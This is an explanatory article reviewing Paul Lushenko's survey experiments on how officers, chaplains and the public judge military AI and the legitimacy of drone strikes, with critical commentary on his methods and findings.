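# Paul Lushenko on trust in military AI and the legitimacy of drone strikes

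## Who Paul Lushenko is and how he measures trust and legitimacy

Paul Lushenko is a US Army lieutenant colonel and political scientist who studies how people judge drones and military artificial intelligence (AI). Most of his research consists of survey experiments, in which respondents are randomly assigned different texts to read so that a researcher can trace differences in their answers to differences in the texts. He has surveyed members of the public, Army chaplains, senior officers and cadets, and has written or edited three books, including *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare* (2024). He is also chief strategist of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

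### From intelligence officer to survey researcher

Lushenko graduated from the US Military Academy at West Point and took a commission as an intelligence officer in 2005, according to an early biography from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. From 2007 he deployed to Iraq and Afghanistan, where he directed intelligence for counterterrorism and counterinsurgency operations. A later biography at The Conversation lists his last operational post as senior intelligence officer of the Joint Special Operations Task Force in Afghanistan. He deployed to combat ten times, according to George Washington University's *Dr. Paul Lushenko*. He earned a doctorate in international relations at Cornell University as one of the Army's Goodpaster Scholars, then taught at the US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, where senior officers study strategy.

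By June 2025, Lushenko was chief strategist of the Joint Counter-small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Office, and that month he discussed mystery drones over American bases on a War College podcast (Lushenko and Spahr, 2025). The Pentagon soon replaced the office with Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on August 28, 2025, according to *Hegseth calls for anti-drone task force* (Olay, 2025). The founding memorandum, reproduced with a summary in Small Wars Journal's *Establishment of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2025), places the task force under the deputy secretary of defense. Its director can buy equipment and spend up to $50 million on any one new effort, and the Pentagon will review after 36 months whether to keep the task force.

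Lushenko stayed on as the task force's chief strategist and still teaches as an adjunct professor at the U.S. Army War College, according to the college's *Paul Lushenko*. In May 2026, Lushenko and Amoroso (2026) wrote *How to Protect the United States Against Drones* as strategists of the task force speaking in a personal capacity. The task force tests counter-drone technology, adds to the arsenal, and coordinates with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Vincent (2026), in *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*, reported that its commander, Brigadier General Matt Ross, told its second summit in August 2026 that it still had "a ton of work to do". In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input* that its latest step was to seek the intelligence agencies' assessments of real-world threats.

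This career helps explain how Lushenko could survey officers at the Army War College and the Naval War College in October 2023, a group that a civilian academic would struggle to reach. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) calls them a convenience sample, meaning that they were chosen because he could reach them, not at random. He acknowledges that they do not represent the US military as a whole. He argues that they are still worth surveying because the next generals and admirals will come from their ranks, and because evidence of what such officers think about AI is extremely rare.

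The same access carries risks. Officers who answer a fellow officer's questionnaire may give the answers they think the military wants, and Lushenko expects that pressure to be strong there because leaders set the culture and subordinates adapt to it. He stripped identifying details from the data in his 2026 study of officers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. His position may also affect which questions he asks. The 2026 study treats officers' skepticism of AI largely as something to overcome so that the military can gain the benefits it expects. A researcher outside the armed forces might first have asked whether the skepticism was justified. Still, Lushenko does not simply repeat the Pentagon's enthusiasm for AI, and his academic work carries a disclaimer that the views in it are his own.

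### Two claims

Lushenko's first claim, made in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), is that military trust in AI "is not a foregone conclusion". Military leaders and scholars often write as if soldiers, who learn to obey, will work with whatever AI their commanders give them. But soldiers can show automation bias, which means they accept a machine's advice too readily and discount evidence against it. They can also show algorithm aversion, which means they reject the advice too readily and may intervene so often that the machine no longer helps. If an order doesn't guarantee trust, it makes sense to ask which features of a system raise or lower it.

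Lushenko's second claim is about how people judge the moral standing of a drone strike. In *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) he argues that they combine concerns about the courage of the attacking soldiers, the soldiers' safety, and the protection of civilians. Scholars had usually tied a strike's moral standing to only one of these. He argues that the mix depends on two features of the strike, which he calls use and constraint. Use is what the strike is for. A tactical strike serves a limited military goal on a recognized battlefield, such as defending troops on the ground. A strategic strike is an instrument of national policy, such as the planned killing of terrorist leaders in a country where the attacker is not openly at war. Constraint is who limits the strike in order to protect civilians, either officials of one state (unilateral) or several states that must agree (multilateral).

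### Trust, support and legitimacy

Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. He borrows this definition from behavioral economics and separates trust from any judgment that the technology is rightful. He notes that some scholars call trust in this sense "calibrated trust", but that term is better kept for trust that matches how reliable the system really is. An officer can wrongly expect a system to work, and Lushenko concedes that what looks like trust may be over-reliance. His surveys record what respondents expect but cannot show whether they are right, because the systems in the surveys are imaginary and have no track record.

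Support means approval of adopting or using a weapon. For his 2023 article on officers, Lushenko asked about trust and support separately, each on a scale from one to five.

Legitimacy is the belief that a use of force is rightful, or "on sound moral and legal footing", as Lushenko and Carter (2024) put it in *US drone warfare faces questions of legitimacy, study of military chaplains shows*. A person can find a strike moral but illegal, or the reverse. A high score on Lushenko's measure means that respondents regard a strike as rightful, but it doesn't show whether the strike broke the law or wronged anyone. Most researchers on drones had asked about support or approval instead. Lushenko (2023), in *Drone Strike*, a commentary on a book by the legal scholar Mitt Regan, argues that legitimacy matters at least as much as support or approval for what states can keep doing with drones.

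Suppose an officer is considering a drone that selects and attacks targets without human oversight. She trusts it because she expects it to hit what it aims at. She also believes that no machine should decide to kill, so she considers its use illegitimate and opposes buying it. Then she learns that a rival army has such drones and concludes that her own army must have them too. She now supports the weapon but still considers its use illegitimate. A colleague who shares her fear of the rival but expects the drone to misfire supports a weapon he does not trust, a combination of attitudes that scholars call the trust paradox.

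### The vignette experiment

In a vignette experiment, randomly assigned groups read different versions of one scenario and then answer the same questions. Lushenko ran one for *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, recruiting 555 Americans online in March 2021 and dividing them at random into five groups. All of them read about a strike by a fictional Country A that caused one civilian casualty and removed a terrorist who was planning to attack the country.

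Four of the groups read two further pieces of information, each group getting a different combination. The first described Country A's use of drones, either as a battlefield tactic or as a pillar of its national security policy. The second described the constraint on its strikes, with Country A either letting its allies approve them through coalition operations or striking without consulting anyone. The fifth group, the control, read neither. Respondents then rated the strike's moral legitimacy from 1 to 10, rated Country A's moral responsibility for the civilian casualty on a similar scale, and explained in their own words what they had considered. The final step was to compare the groups' average ratings.

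With enough people in each group, randomization should spread hawks and doves, young and old, about evenly across the groups, so a gap between averages larger than chance would produce must come from the text. The invented country names discourage respondents from simply reporting what they already think of American strikes.

But a vignette can show only that the text as a whole made a difference. In the strategic version, Country A also has the most drones in the world, bases them across the globe and prefers drone strikes to raids. In the tactical version, it has few drones, no global bases and a preference for raids. If the groups' ratings differ, the cause could be the purpose of the strike or unease about a dominant military power, and the design cannot separate the two.

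### The conjoint experiment

A conjoint experiment is better at pulling such bundles apart, because it varies many features independently and asks each person to rate several cases. Lushenko used one for the 2026 paper, again with officers from the two war colleges. They imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of comparable strength. Each then saw a profile of the technology with nine features:

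- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes, intelligence collection or protection
- the level of precision
- the degree of autonomy, from manual control through mixed-initiative systems, which share control with a human, to full autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of friendly soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission (low, medium or high)
- the regulation (none, domestic or international)
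- another country that has adopted the technology, such as China, France or Saudi Arabia

A computer generated each profile by picking the level of every feature at random, with each level equally likely. Officers rated their trust in what the profile described from one ("strong distrust") to five ("strong trust"). Each officer rated nine profiles, so the method suits small, hard-to-reach samples. Nine ratings from one officer provide less information than one rating from each of nine officers, because a skeptic will tend to be skeptical throughout. Lushenko adjusts his margins of error for this.

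Independent randomization produces some odd profiles, such as a communications relay that causes civilian deaths. Lushenko accepts them because, he argues, military planning is full of uncertainty anyway. That defense is a little weak, since even a planner unsure of a radio relay's effects would know that it is unlikely to kill hundreds of people.

Two other features of the design matter more for interpreting the ratings. The paper is about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war, but the profiles describe equipment that an army uses once a war has begun. Lushenko argues that senior officers apply much the same standards at every level of war, and he invites researchers who doubt this to write scenarios specifically about strategic deliberation. The design also somewhat blurs trust and legitimacy. Civilian deaths and international regulation bear on whether a weapon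 is legitimate at least as much as on whether it works, and an officer who takes "trust" to mean moral approval will rate the profiles on that basis.

### How to read the scores

Lushenko converts the five-point answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The conversion is

score = (answer − 1) / 4

so that answers of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. The neutral midpoint is 0.50. A change of 0.10 on the new scale equals 0.4 of a point on the old one, less than half the distance between neighboring answers. (The drone-strike survey kept its original scale of 1 to 10, where the midpoint is 5.5 and one point covers a ninth of the range.) Averaging the scores assumes that the steps are equal, for example that moving from strong distrust to distrust is as large a change as moving from neutral to trust.

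Two statistics summarize a conjoint experiment. The marginal mean is the average rating of all profiles that share one feature, whatever their other features happen to be. The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the average change in the rating when one feature switches from its baseline level to another. With independent randomization, the AMCE is in essence the difference between two marginal means:

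AMCE = marginal mean of the new level − marginal mean of the baseline level

Suppose, using invented numbers, that profiles without regulation average 0.55 and profiles with international regulation average 0.63. These averages are the marginal means. The AMCE of international regulation relative to no regulation is the difference, 0.08, or about a third of a point on the original scale.

An AMCE therefore has no meaning without its baseline. Lushenko compares full autonomy with mixed-initiative control, for instance, and every other purpose with strikes. Choosing a different baseline for the same answers would change the AMCEs but not the marginal means. He also treats an effect as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10 percent of the time, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. His nine features yield more than twenty comparisons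 with a baseline, so about two would pass that test even if no feature mattered, and effects that barely pass deserve little weight.

The AMCE is a change in the average rating, although the 2026 paper describes it as a change in the probability that servicemembers trust AI. That description would be right if officers had answered yes or no, because the average of ones and zeros is the share who said yes, but they gave ratings. An average of 0.60 could mean that 60 percent answered "strong trust" and the rest "strong distrust", or that 60 percent were neutral and 40 percent chose the next answer up. Similarly, an AMCE of 0.10 means that the average answer rose by 0.4 of a point, not that another 10 percent of officers came to trust the system.

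## What makes a drone strike legitimate to the public and to chaplains

Before Lushenko's surveys, scholars usually traced the legitimacy of a drone strike to a single norm. The ethicist Christian Enemark calls drones "post-heroic" and considers them illegitimate because their operators face no danger from the people they kill. By contrast, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that officials have a moral duty to use drones where doing so spares soldiers from harm. Mitt Regan, the legal scholar whose book Lushenko discussed in 2023, links perceived legitimacy to avoiding civilian deaths. Lushenko sets out these positions in an article for the Modern War Institute and replies that people combine the norms.

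Only Regan's view competes directly with that reply, because it concerns what people perceive, while Enemark and Strawser argue about what is right. If few Americans think about courage when they judge a strike, anyone who assumed they do was wrong, but Enemark can still argue that they should.

Lushenko also criticizes the habit of treating US counterterrorism strikes as representative of drone warfare in general. Scholars focused on these strikes because American respondents are easy to reach, watchdog groups keep better records of US strikes than of any other country's, and many scholars took American opinion as an indicator of world opinion. But, as Lushenko points out, US counterterrorism strikes no longer make up most drone operations, so people's views of them may reveal little about their views of a government bombing rebels at home.

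In an earlier edited book, *Drones and Global Order*, Lushenko, Bose and Maley (2022) examine how drone warfare affects global order, meaning the pattern of relations among states that helps them achieve security, stability and prosperity. They argue that drones create contradictions in the pillars of that order. Two pillars are structural (the hierarchy among states and the spread of military capabilities) and two are normative (the equal sovereignty of states and the laws of war). Their main finding is that drone warfare can sometimes strengthen global order as well as threaten it. For example, a fragile government might invite foreign strikes to help it regain territory from an armed group. Such an arrangement can break down, as it did in Pakistan. President Pervez Musharraf may have welcomed US strikes in 2004, but he later withdrew his consent, and the Obama administration expanded the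 campaign anyway.

### Four patterns of drone strikes

Lushenko and the Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps named four patterns of drone strikes in a 2022 Brookings commentary, *What makes a drone strike “legitimate” in the eyes of the public?* The patterns combine how strikes are used (tactically or strategically) with how they are constrained (unilaterally or multilaterally).

| | Unilateral constraint | Multilateral constraint |
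|---|---|---|
| **Strategic use** | *Over-the-horizon strikes:* the US campaign against al-Qaeda in Pakistan | *Aerial occupation:* US strikes during the 2011 intervention in Libya |
| **Tactical use** | *Predatory strikes:* Ethiopia's strikes on Tigrayan forces | *Juridical strikes:* French strikes in Mali |

Unilateral constraint can still be strict. In 2013, President Obama announced that the United States would strike outside active war zones only with "near certainty" that no civilians would die. Lushenko credits the policy with cutting civilian deaths in Pakistan from about 13 a month to one or fewer. Multilateral constraint ranges from United Nations approval to the African Union's role in coordinating operations in Somalia.

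Sorting real strikes into the four cells takes judgment. Lushenko's standard example of strategic use is the killing of terrorist leaders, yet he classifies as tactical the August 2021 French strike that killed Adnan Abu Walid al-Sahrawi, the Islamic State's leader in the region. Presumably he counts any strike within a recognized theater of operations as tactical, whoever the target is.

### The 2021 survey of Americans

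Lushenko predicted before the March 2021 experiment that Americans would favor tactical strikes under multilateral constraint, and they did. That pattern scored 1.11 points higher than the control group on the ten-point legitimacy scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 1.74), after controlling for respondents' sex, education and political attitudes. The other three patterns differed from the control by between −0.11 and +0.27 points, which could easily be due to chance. The average rating across the four patterns was 6.2, a little above the midpoint.

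Respondents' existing views mattered at least as much. They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that military force has a role in international affairs, and each step up went with a rise of 1.15 points, about the same as the effect of the best-rated pattern. Two Americans two steps apart on that scale will therefore tend to differ more about the same strike than one American would about two different strikes.

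The wording leaves some doubt about why multilateral constraint helped. Respondents in the multilateral groups read that allies check the intelligence, confirm the target's location and take steps to protect civilians, such as making sure the target is alone. Respondents in the unilateral groups read only that the country's political leaders had adopted a process for validating targets. The higher rating could reflect approval by allies or just the more careful procedure described in the text.

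Respondents who read about tactical, multilateral strikes held the country about as responsible for the civilian casualty as the control group did, with no statistically significant difference between them. Lushenko concludes that a country striking in this way can escape blame altogether. The result doesn't show this, because the control group, which was told nothing about the country's drone policy, had read about the same casualty and may well have blamed the country for it.

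Lushenko's evidence that people combine norms comes from their written explanations, which he coded by hand as being about courage, soldiers' safety, civilians' safety or a mixture. Courage came up in only about eight answers per group. Soldiers' safety was the most common theme among people who read about strategic strikes with multilateral constraint. Civilians' safety was the most common among those who read about unilateral strategic strikes or multilateral tactical strikes. The group that read about unilateral tactical strikes gave the most mixed answers and took about two minutes longer to complete the survey, which he interprets as a clash of intuitions.

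These shifts support his claim that the circumstances of a strike affect which norm people think of, but they are weaker evidence that individuals combine norms. If half a group mentions only soldiers and the other half only civilians, the group draws on two norms although nobody in it has combined them. Only the answers coded as mixtures bear directly on whether individuals combine norms, and Lushenko also put the few answers he could not classify in that category.

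### Americans and the French

Two further studies compared Americans with the French. In one, Lushenko, Kreps and Shyam Raman, then a doctoral student at Cornell, tested whether international approval affects public views of drone strikes. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,800 people across the two countries, according to Hanchett (2022) in *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare*. Respondents supported strikes more and saw them as more legitimate when the strikes had international approval and appeared to comply with international law.

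The two publics disagreed about strikes without approval. French respondents considered any unilateral strike less legitimate, even one by France, while Americans considered unilateral strikes by their own country more legitimate and more worthy of support. Hanchett reports that these differences were statistically significant, but not how large they were.

The other study became the core of *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare* (2024), which Lushenko wrote with Raman. The researchers randomly assigned 914 American and 909 French respondents to a control group or to one of eight versions of a strike by a fictional country. The versions differed in how the drone was used, how its use was constrained, and whether a civilian died. Respondents rated the strike's legitimacy from 1 to 10.

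The French preferred tactical strikes under multilateral constraint, whether or not a civilian died. Americans rated strategic strikes highest. When no civilian died, the kind of constraint made no difference to them, but after a civilian death they preferred multilateral constraint. Each public thus favored roughly what its own government does, although the striking country in the scenario was fictional.

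To find out why, Lushenko and Kreps used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular belief. They report in Brookings that about 20 percent of French perceptions of legitimacy reflected a belief that military force has a role in international affairs. Belief in the great powers' responsibility for security and sensitivity to civilian casualties accounted for about 7.5 percent each. Americans emphasized international law, which surprised the researchers because over-the-horizon strikes usually violate another state's sovereignty. These percentages are less certain than the ratings because the researchers randomized the strikes but not the beliefs, so another attitude that accompanies a belief could explain the effect.

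The American result also conflicts with the 2021 survey, in which tactical strikes under multilateral constraint ranked highest. The surveys agree on constraint when a civilian has died, since every 2021 scenario included a civilian casualty and Americans in the later study also wanted multilateral constraint in that case. They still disagree on tactical or strategic use, possibly because they described strategic use differently. The 2021 text portrayed a dominant drone power, while the later text described a country whose leaders frequently used drones for targeted killing.

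Lushenko's policy writing contains the same conflict. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he used the 2021 survey to argue that officials must justify over-the-horizon strikes because Americans discount their legitimacy. In 2024, Lushenko and Carter wrote that Americans see these strikes as the most legitimate kind. Both articles give much the same advice, to explain the strikes openly, but that advice can't rest on both premises.

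### What Army chaplains think

Army regulations make chaplains advisers to commanders on the morality of force, and chaplains also counsel the soldiers who operate drones. It is uncertain how much commanders listen to them, and the political scientist Ron Hassner found no evidence that chaplains had ever restrained a war. Chaplains are still a useful comparison with the public because their job involves thinking about right conduct in war.

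In February 2024, Lushenko and Keith Carter, an associate dean at the Naval War College and retired Army officer, surveyed 283 Army chaplains. They replaced the distinction between tactical and strategic use with one between strikes in declared and undeclared theaters. A declared theater was a conflict zone that had United Nations approval and US troops on the ground, while an undeclared theater had neither. They also varied the targeting standard. Near certainty meant commanders approved strikes likely to cause no civilian casualties, while reasonable certainty allowed for some. A control group read only that the US military had used drones against terrorists abroad since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

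Chaplains then rated the rightfulness of the strikes, their legality, and their own support for the strikes, each from 1 to 5. The table shows how each average rating differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks a difference statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Location and targeting standard | Rightful | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Declared theater, near certainty | +7.3%* | +7.2%* |
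| Declared theater, reasonable certainty | −5.9% | −1.8% |
| Undeclared theater, near certainty | −7.8% | about −20%* |
| Undeclared theater, reasonable certainty | −18.2%* | about −20%* |

Moral and legal judgments mostly moved together, but they diverged on carefully controlled strikes in undeclared theaters. Chaplains rated these strikes about a fifth less legal than the control group did, while the drop in their moral rating was small enough to be due to chance. A strict targeting standard seems to have made the strikes more morally acceptable without making them seem more lawful.

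The wording probably accounts for some of the legal result, because telling chaplains that the United Nations has not sanctioned a conflict gives them a reason to doubt that the strikes are legal. The text also ties UN approval to the presence of American troops, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

Chaplains supported near-certainty strikes in declared theaters more than any other kind, but less than their legitimacy ratings would suggest. For these strikes, legal and moral ratings correlated with each other at 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match, while support correlated with each of them at only about 0.5. Lushenko and Carter call this gap a "legitimacy paradox" and attribute it to worries about the strikes' legality, the quality of the intelligence, the sovereignty of the countries hit and the consequences for national security. Some chaplains also feared abuse, and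 one wrote that drones had made the military sloppy.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the open-ended question asked chaplains what they had considered when judging legitimacy, not why they withheld support. There may also be little paradox, since calling a strike legitimate means that a commander is permitted to order it, and a chaplain can accept that while thinking the strike unwise.

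Lushenko and Carter contrast the chaplains, who regard over-the-horizon strikes as illegitimate, with the American public, which rates them highest. But the two groups read different texts, and the public rated a fictional country's strike on a ten-point scale, while the chaplains rated American strikes on a five-point scale. Differences between the questionnaires may therefore explain some of the gap.

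### Chapa's objections

The defense press warmly received Lushenko and Raman's book *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare*. A 2024 C4ISRNET article of the same title praised it for breaking new ground. Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer with a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, is far more critical in his 2025 review, which also shares the book's title. He argues that the book doesn't adequately define "legitimate" or "drone warfare".

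Lushenko and Raman define drone warfare by how strikes are used and constrained. Chapa replies that a good definition must cover every real case and exclude everything else. Theirs does not cover the October 2016 strike in which the United States killed the al-Qaeda leader Faruq al-Qatari in Afghanistan. The strike was not tactical in the book's sense, because it was deliberately planned, had a long-term purpose and did not support ground troops. It was not strategic either, because Afghanistan was a declared theater. The definition also fails to exclude the 2006 attack in which piloted F-16s killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a terrorist leader in Iraq. Chapa admits that adding the word "drone" would fix this second problem.

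The Qatari case is harder to deal with. Chapa estimates that a third of drone strikes in Afghanistan from 2015 to 2020 fit neither category, but that figure is shaky. It is based on 90 strikes with a known purpose, in a database that combines air and drone strikes and gives no purpose for the vast majority. Still, one clear counterexample shows that the scheme has a gap. Lushenko had avoided this gap in his Modern War Institute article, which includes the killing of an enemy leader among tactical strikes in declared theaters. The gap doesn't invalidate the experiment, which needs only clear differences between its scenarios. But the results offer little guidance on how people would judge the planned killing of a leader on a declared battlefield, which is not a rare kind of strike.

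Chapa objects that the survey confuses whether a state is entitled to use drones with whether a particular strike was right. The instructions defined legitimacy as "how right or wrong you perceive the strike to be". Respondents then read about the country's general practices and rated the legitimacy of its "use of the drone strike". In the research Chapa cites, legitimacy describes systems and institutions, and rightness describes particular acts. A respondent who thought that the state was entitled to use drones but that this strike was wrong, or the reverse, would not know which opinion to report.

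The question's wording partly answers his objection. A respondent who followed the instructions knew that the question was about the rightness of the strike, and people ordinarily speak of a legitimate target or a legitimate use of force. But this answer weakens Lushenko's 2023 defense of measuring legitimacy, which was that the public does not dispute security policies it considers appropriate. A rating of one strike is at best indirect evidence of how people view a policy. Asking about the strike and the policy separately would settle the matter. The chaplain experiment partly does this by separating rightness from legality and asking about US strikes as a practice.

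Chapa also objects that respondents knew much about the attacking country but almost nothing about the target, described only as "a terrorist". They could not weigh what the strike would prevent against the harm it would do. Every version omitted this information, so the omission can't by itself explain the differences between versions, although respondents may have imagined a more dangerous target when the strike was strategic. The omission matters more for the overall level of the ratings. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) warns that "terrorist" targets may artificially raise approval in such experiments, and an earlier article at Good Authority makes a similar point about polls on drones. The ratings may therefore be a poor guide to how people would judge strikes on, for instance, another state's soldiers.

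Respondents read that the country used drones strategically "even if doing so erodes the sovereignty of other states", and Chapa argues that they would learn from this phrase that the practice is wrong. If so, the phrase should have lowered ratings of strategic strikes. Americans still rated those strikes highest, so the phrase cannot have produced their preference and may have made it look weaker than it was. The objection is a bigger problem for the French preference for tactical strikes, which the wording could have helped produce.

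A more basic problem is that the control group also read about a drone strike, so the study compares drone strikes only with one another. Chapa rightly concludes that the findings may hold equally for piloted aircraft, and the same is true of the chaplain experiment. A version in which a piloted jet carries out the same strike would show whether the drone itself makes any difference.

Chapa credits the book with showing how French and American opinion differ and with discovering, through interviews with former officials, that Obama's stricter rules took effect in Pakistan in 2011, two years before he announced them. Lushenko's own 2022 article had dated the fall in civilian deaths from 2013. But the book also estimates that the rules saved 284 civilians and prevented the radicalization of up to 6,000 Pakistanis, assuming that each civilian death creates 20 terrorists. Chapa traced that ratio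 to a military PowerPoint slide about insurgents in Afghanistan, which gives no source for it.

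## What makes officers, cadets and the public trust military AI

Lushenko argues that soldiers' trust in AI depends on how a system is designed, what results it produces and who oversees it. He rejects the assumption, common in writing about future war, that soldiers will simply trust AI. As an example of that assumption, he cites Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who in 2024 imagined soldiers sipping coffee in their offices while an AI system manages robotic weapons.

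Some of Lushenko's opponents are closer to him than he suggests. He criticizes the scholar James Johnson for assuming that AI will automatically instill trust, but also quotes Johnson's view that people trust machines more as the machines' information becomes more reliable. Some earlier evidence also supports Lushenko. In 2017 Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that troops who coordinate air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground forces were under fire, although drone operators disputed their findings.

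### The trust paradox

The idea that people support AI they do not trust comes from a study Lushenko co-wrote, *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 1,008 American adults in October 2022. Its conjoint experiment described AI used in armed drones, police surveillance, driverless cars, surgery or social media moderation, and varied the system's autonomy, its precision and who regulated it. Respondents rated their support for each use and their trust in it on five-point scales.

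Average support exceeded average trust in all five fields. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.059 for police surveillance, 0.054 for armed drones and 0.045 for social media moderation, the smallest of the five. These gaps are statistically significant but small. The gap for drones equals about a fifth of a point on the original scale, as if one trust rating in five were one point below the matching support rating and the rest were identical.

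Higher average support than average trust also doesn't show that people support what they distrust. For the study's baseline profile, a car under full human control with 85 percent precision, average support was 3.27 and average trust was 3.10. Both are slightly above the neutral 3, so the typical respondent mildly supported and mildly trusted the technology. A direct test would count the people who support a use but say they distrust it.

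The features of a system affected trust and support in the same direction. Raising precision from 85 to 99 percent increased trust by 0.37 points, while full autonomy reduced it by 0.12 compared with human control. Who did the regulating (government agencies, private companies or users) made no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, Kreps and colleagues looked for beliefs that might explain the paradox. Four accounted for part of people's attitudes: fear of missing out, a judgment that the benefits outweigh the risks, a belief that AI is an efficient substitute for people, and optimism about future safeguards. But this analysis covered social media moderation, not drones, and the beliefs accounted for trust almost exactly as they did for support, so they can't explain why one is higher than the other. The pattern reversed for drones, where reading about the AI-enabled technology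 lowered support more than trust, compared with a control group that read only a sentence about advances in AI. The researchers caution that the experiment does not test the paradox directly.

### Four types of AI warfare

In his October 2023 survey, Lushenko asked war-college officers the same two questions. A baseline group read about an AI-enabled military technology without being told who controlled it or what decisions it made. Four other groups each read about one type of AI warfare.

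| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactical decisions** | *Centaur:* AI helps find targets, and humans decide whether to attack | *Minotaur:* AI directs soldiers, ships or aircraft in combat |
| **Strategic decisions** | *Mosaic:* AI forecasts enemy moves and proposes strategies, and humans choose | *Singleton:* AI acts as a general and shapes the whole war effort |

The analyst Paul Scharre popularized the image of the centaur, with a human head directing an animal's body. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke replied in 2023 that the minotaur, with a bull's head on a human body, was a better forecast, because machines would make more of the decisions and people would do more of the dangerous work.

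Compared with the baseline group, officers' trust was 18.8 percent lower for singleton warfare and 10.5 percent lower for mosaic warfare. Both differences in average trust were statistically significant, but when Lushenko estimated the average marginal effect of each type, only singleton warfare had a significant effect. Support for singleton warfare was also 18.3 percent lower, while support for minotaur warfare was about 6.5 percent higher, making it the most popular of the four types.

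Lushenko concludes that officers consistently prefer human control. The evidence for this is good at the strategic level, where trust fell less when humans kept oversight. But both declines in trust he reports are for strategic uses, including mosaic warfare, in which humans remain in charge. Using AI for strategy therefore seems to lower trust whether or not humans have the final word. At the tactical level, officers supported minotaur warfare more than centaur warfare, which is evidence against a preference for human control. The results fit better with scholar Kenneth Payne's remark, which Lushenko quotes with approval, that "warbots will make incredible combatants, but limited strategists."

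Lushenko also finds the trust paradox in officers' attitudes toward minotaur warfare, which they supported significantly more than they trusted. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Sparrow and Henschke, he explained that senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because their superiors call AI decisive for staying ahead of adversaries. That may be so, but the survey didn't test it by varying what superiors say. Officers could also reach the same position without any pressure, since supporting a weapon that may fail is reasonable if the alternatives are worse, or if adopting it is the way to find out whether it works. Trust and support are different enough that the officers' answers need not be contradictory, as with the chaplains who rated some strikes as legitimate but gave them less support.

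Officers who thought that the United States had a moral duty to use military AI abroad trusted it more, as did those who feared falling behind in an arms race. More educated officers trusted it less, whereas in the public study more educated people trusted AI more. The link with the arms race is odd if trust means expecting a system to work, since a rival buying a weapon is no evidence that one's own will be reliable. Some officers may have used the trust scale to express general approval.

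### Which features raised officers' trust

The conjoint experiment from the same month shows more precisely what officers wanted. Lushenko previewed its findings in his November 2023 article on the vignette survey. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) gave a fuller account, and the full paper followed in January 2026. Nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 usable ratings. Their answers were fairly consistent. When Lushenko showed them the same scenario before and after the main task, their answers agreed 87 percent of the time.

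The table gives the marginal mean and the AMCE, or change from the baseline, for the levels that moved trust most clearly.

| Level | Marginal mean | AMCE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | .47 | −.31 | 0–2 deaths |
| Maximum precision | .70 | +.11 | Moderate precision |
| Full autonomy | .59 | −.09 | Mixed-initiative control |
| International regulation | .67 | +.09 | No regulation |
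| Intelligence collection | .68 | +.07 | Strikes |
| Protection of forces | .66 | +.05 | Strikes |
| High contribution to the mission | .67 | +.05 | Medium contribution |

Civilian deaths affected trust far more than anything else. They lowered it by 1.24 points on the five-point scale (AMCE −.31), enough to take an average officer from nearly "trust" to just below neutral. Autonomy had a much smaller effect. Mixed-initiative systems averaged .68 and fully autonomous ones .59, a difference of 0.36 points on the same scale. Officers also trusted mixed-initiative systems more than manually operated ones, so they wanted shared control rather than as much human control as possible.

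These scores also qualify Lushenko's description of officers as skeptical. The .59 for full autonomy corresponds to 3.36 on the original scale, on the trusting side of neutral. Of the levels he discusses, only the highest number of civilian deaths pulled average trust below the midpoint. Officers' trust was conditional, as he says, but most of the conditions he tested raised or lowered it without making them distrustful.

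Some features mattered more in combination. Combining full autonomy with strikes reduced trust by .12, while combining mixed-initiative control with protection or communications raised it by .11. One officer said that a strike system with no human to hold accountable would need precision above 95 percent. More than about 20 civilian deaths lowered trust regardless of how much the system helped the mission.

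Lushenko takes the officers' concern for civilians as evidence against Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, scholars who argue that remote weapons erode moral restraint. The officers' answers show that they hold the norm of protecting civilians, but not whether it would survive years of using such weapons, which is what Renic and Schwarz worry about. Lushenko also infers that officers accept some losses among their own troops, but the profiles varied in how many soldiers the technology saved, not in how many died.

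Lushenko emphasizes international regulation more than his results support. Systems under international regulation averaged .67 and systems under US regulation .66, and the difference was not statistically significant. Having some regulation instead of none raised trust, although a few officers wrote that they wanted international oversight in particular. The lack of a significant difference between regulators fits the public study, in which every profile had a regulator and the choice of regulator made no difference.

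### Platform and rival adopters

Two of Lushenko's predictions failed. He had expected officers to trust ground-based systems most, because violence on the ground is more vivid to commanders than combat in the air or in space, but the platform made no meaningful difference. He had also expected trust to rise when an adversary had adopted the technology. Average trust was around .65 whether the other adopter was China, Russia, an ally or a partner.

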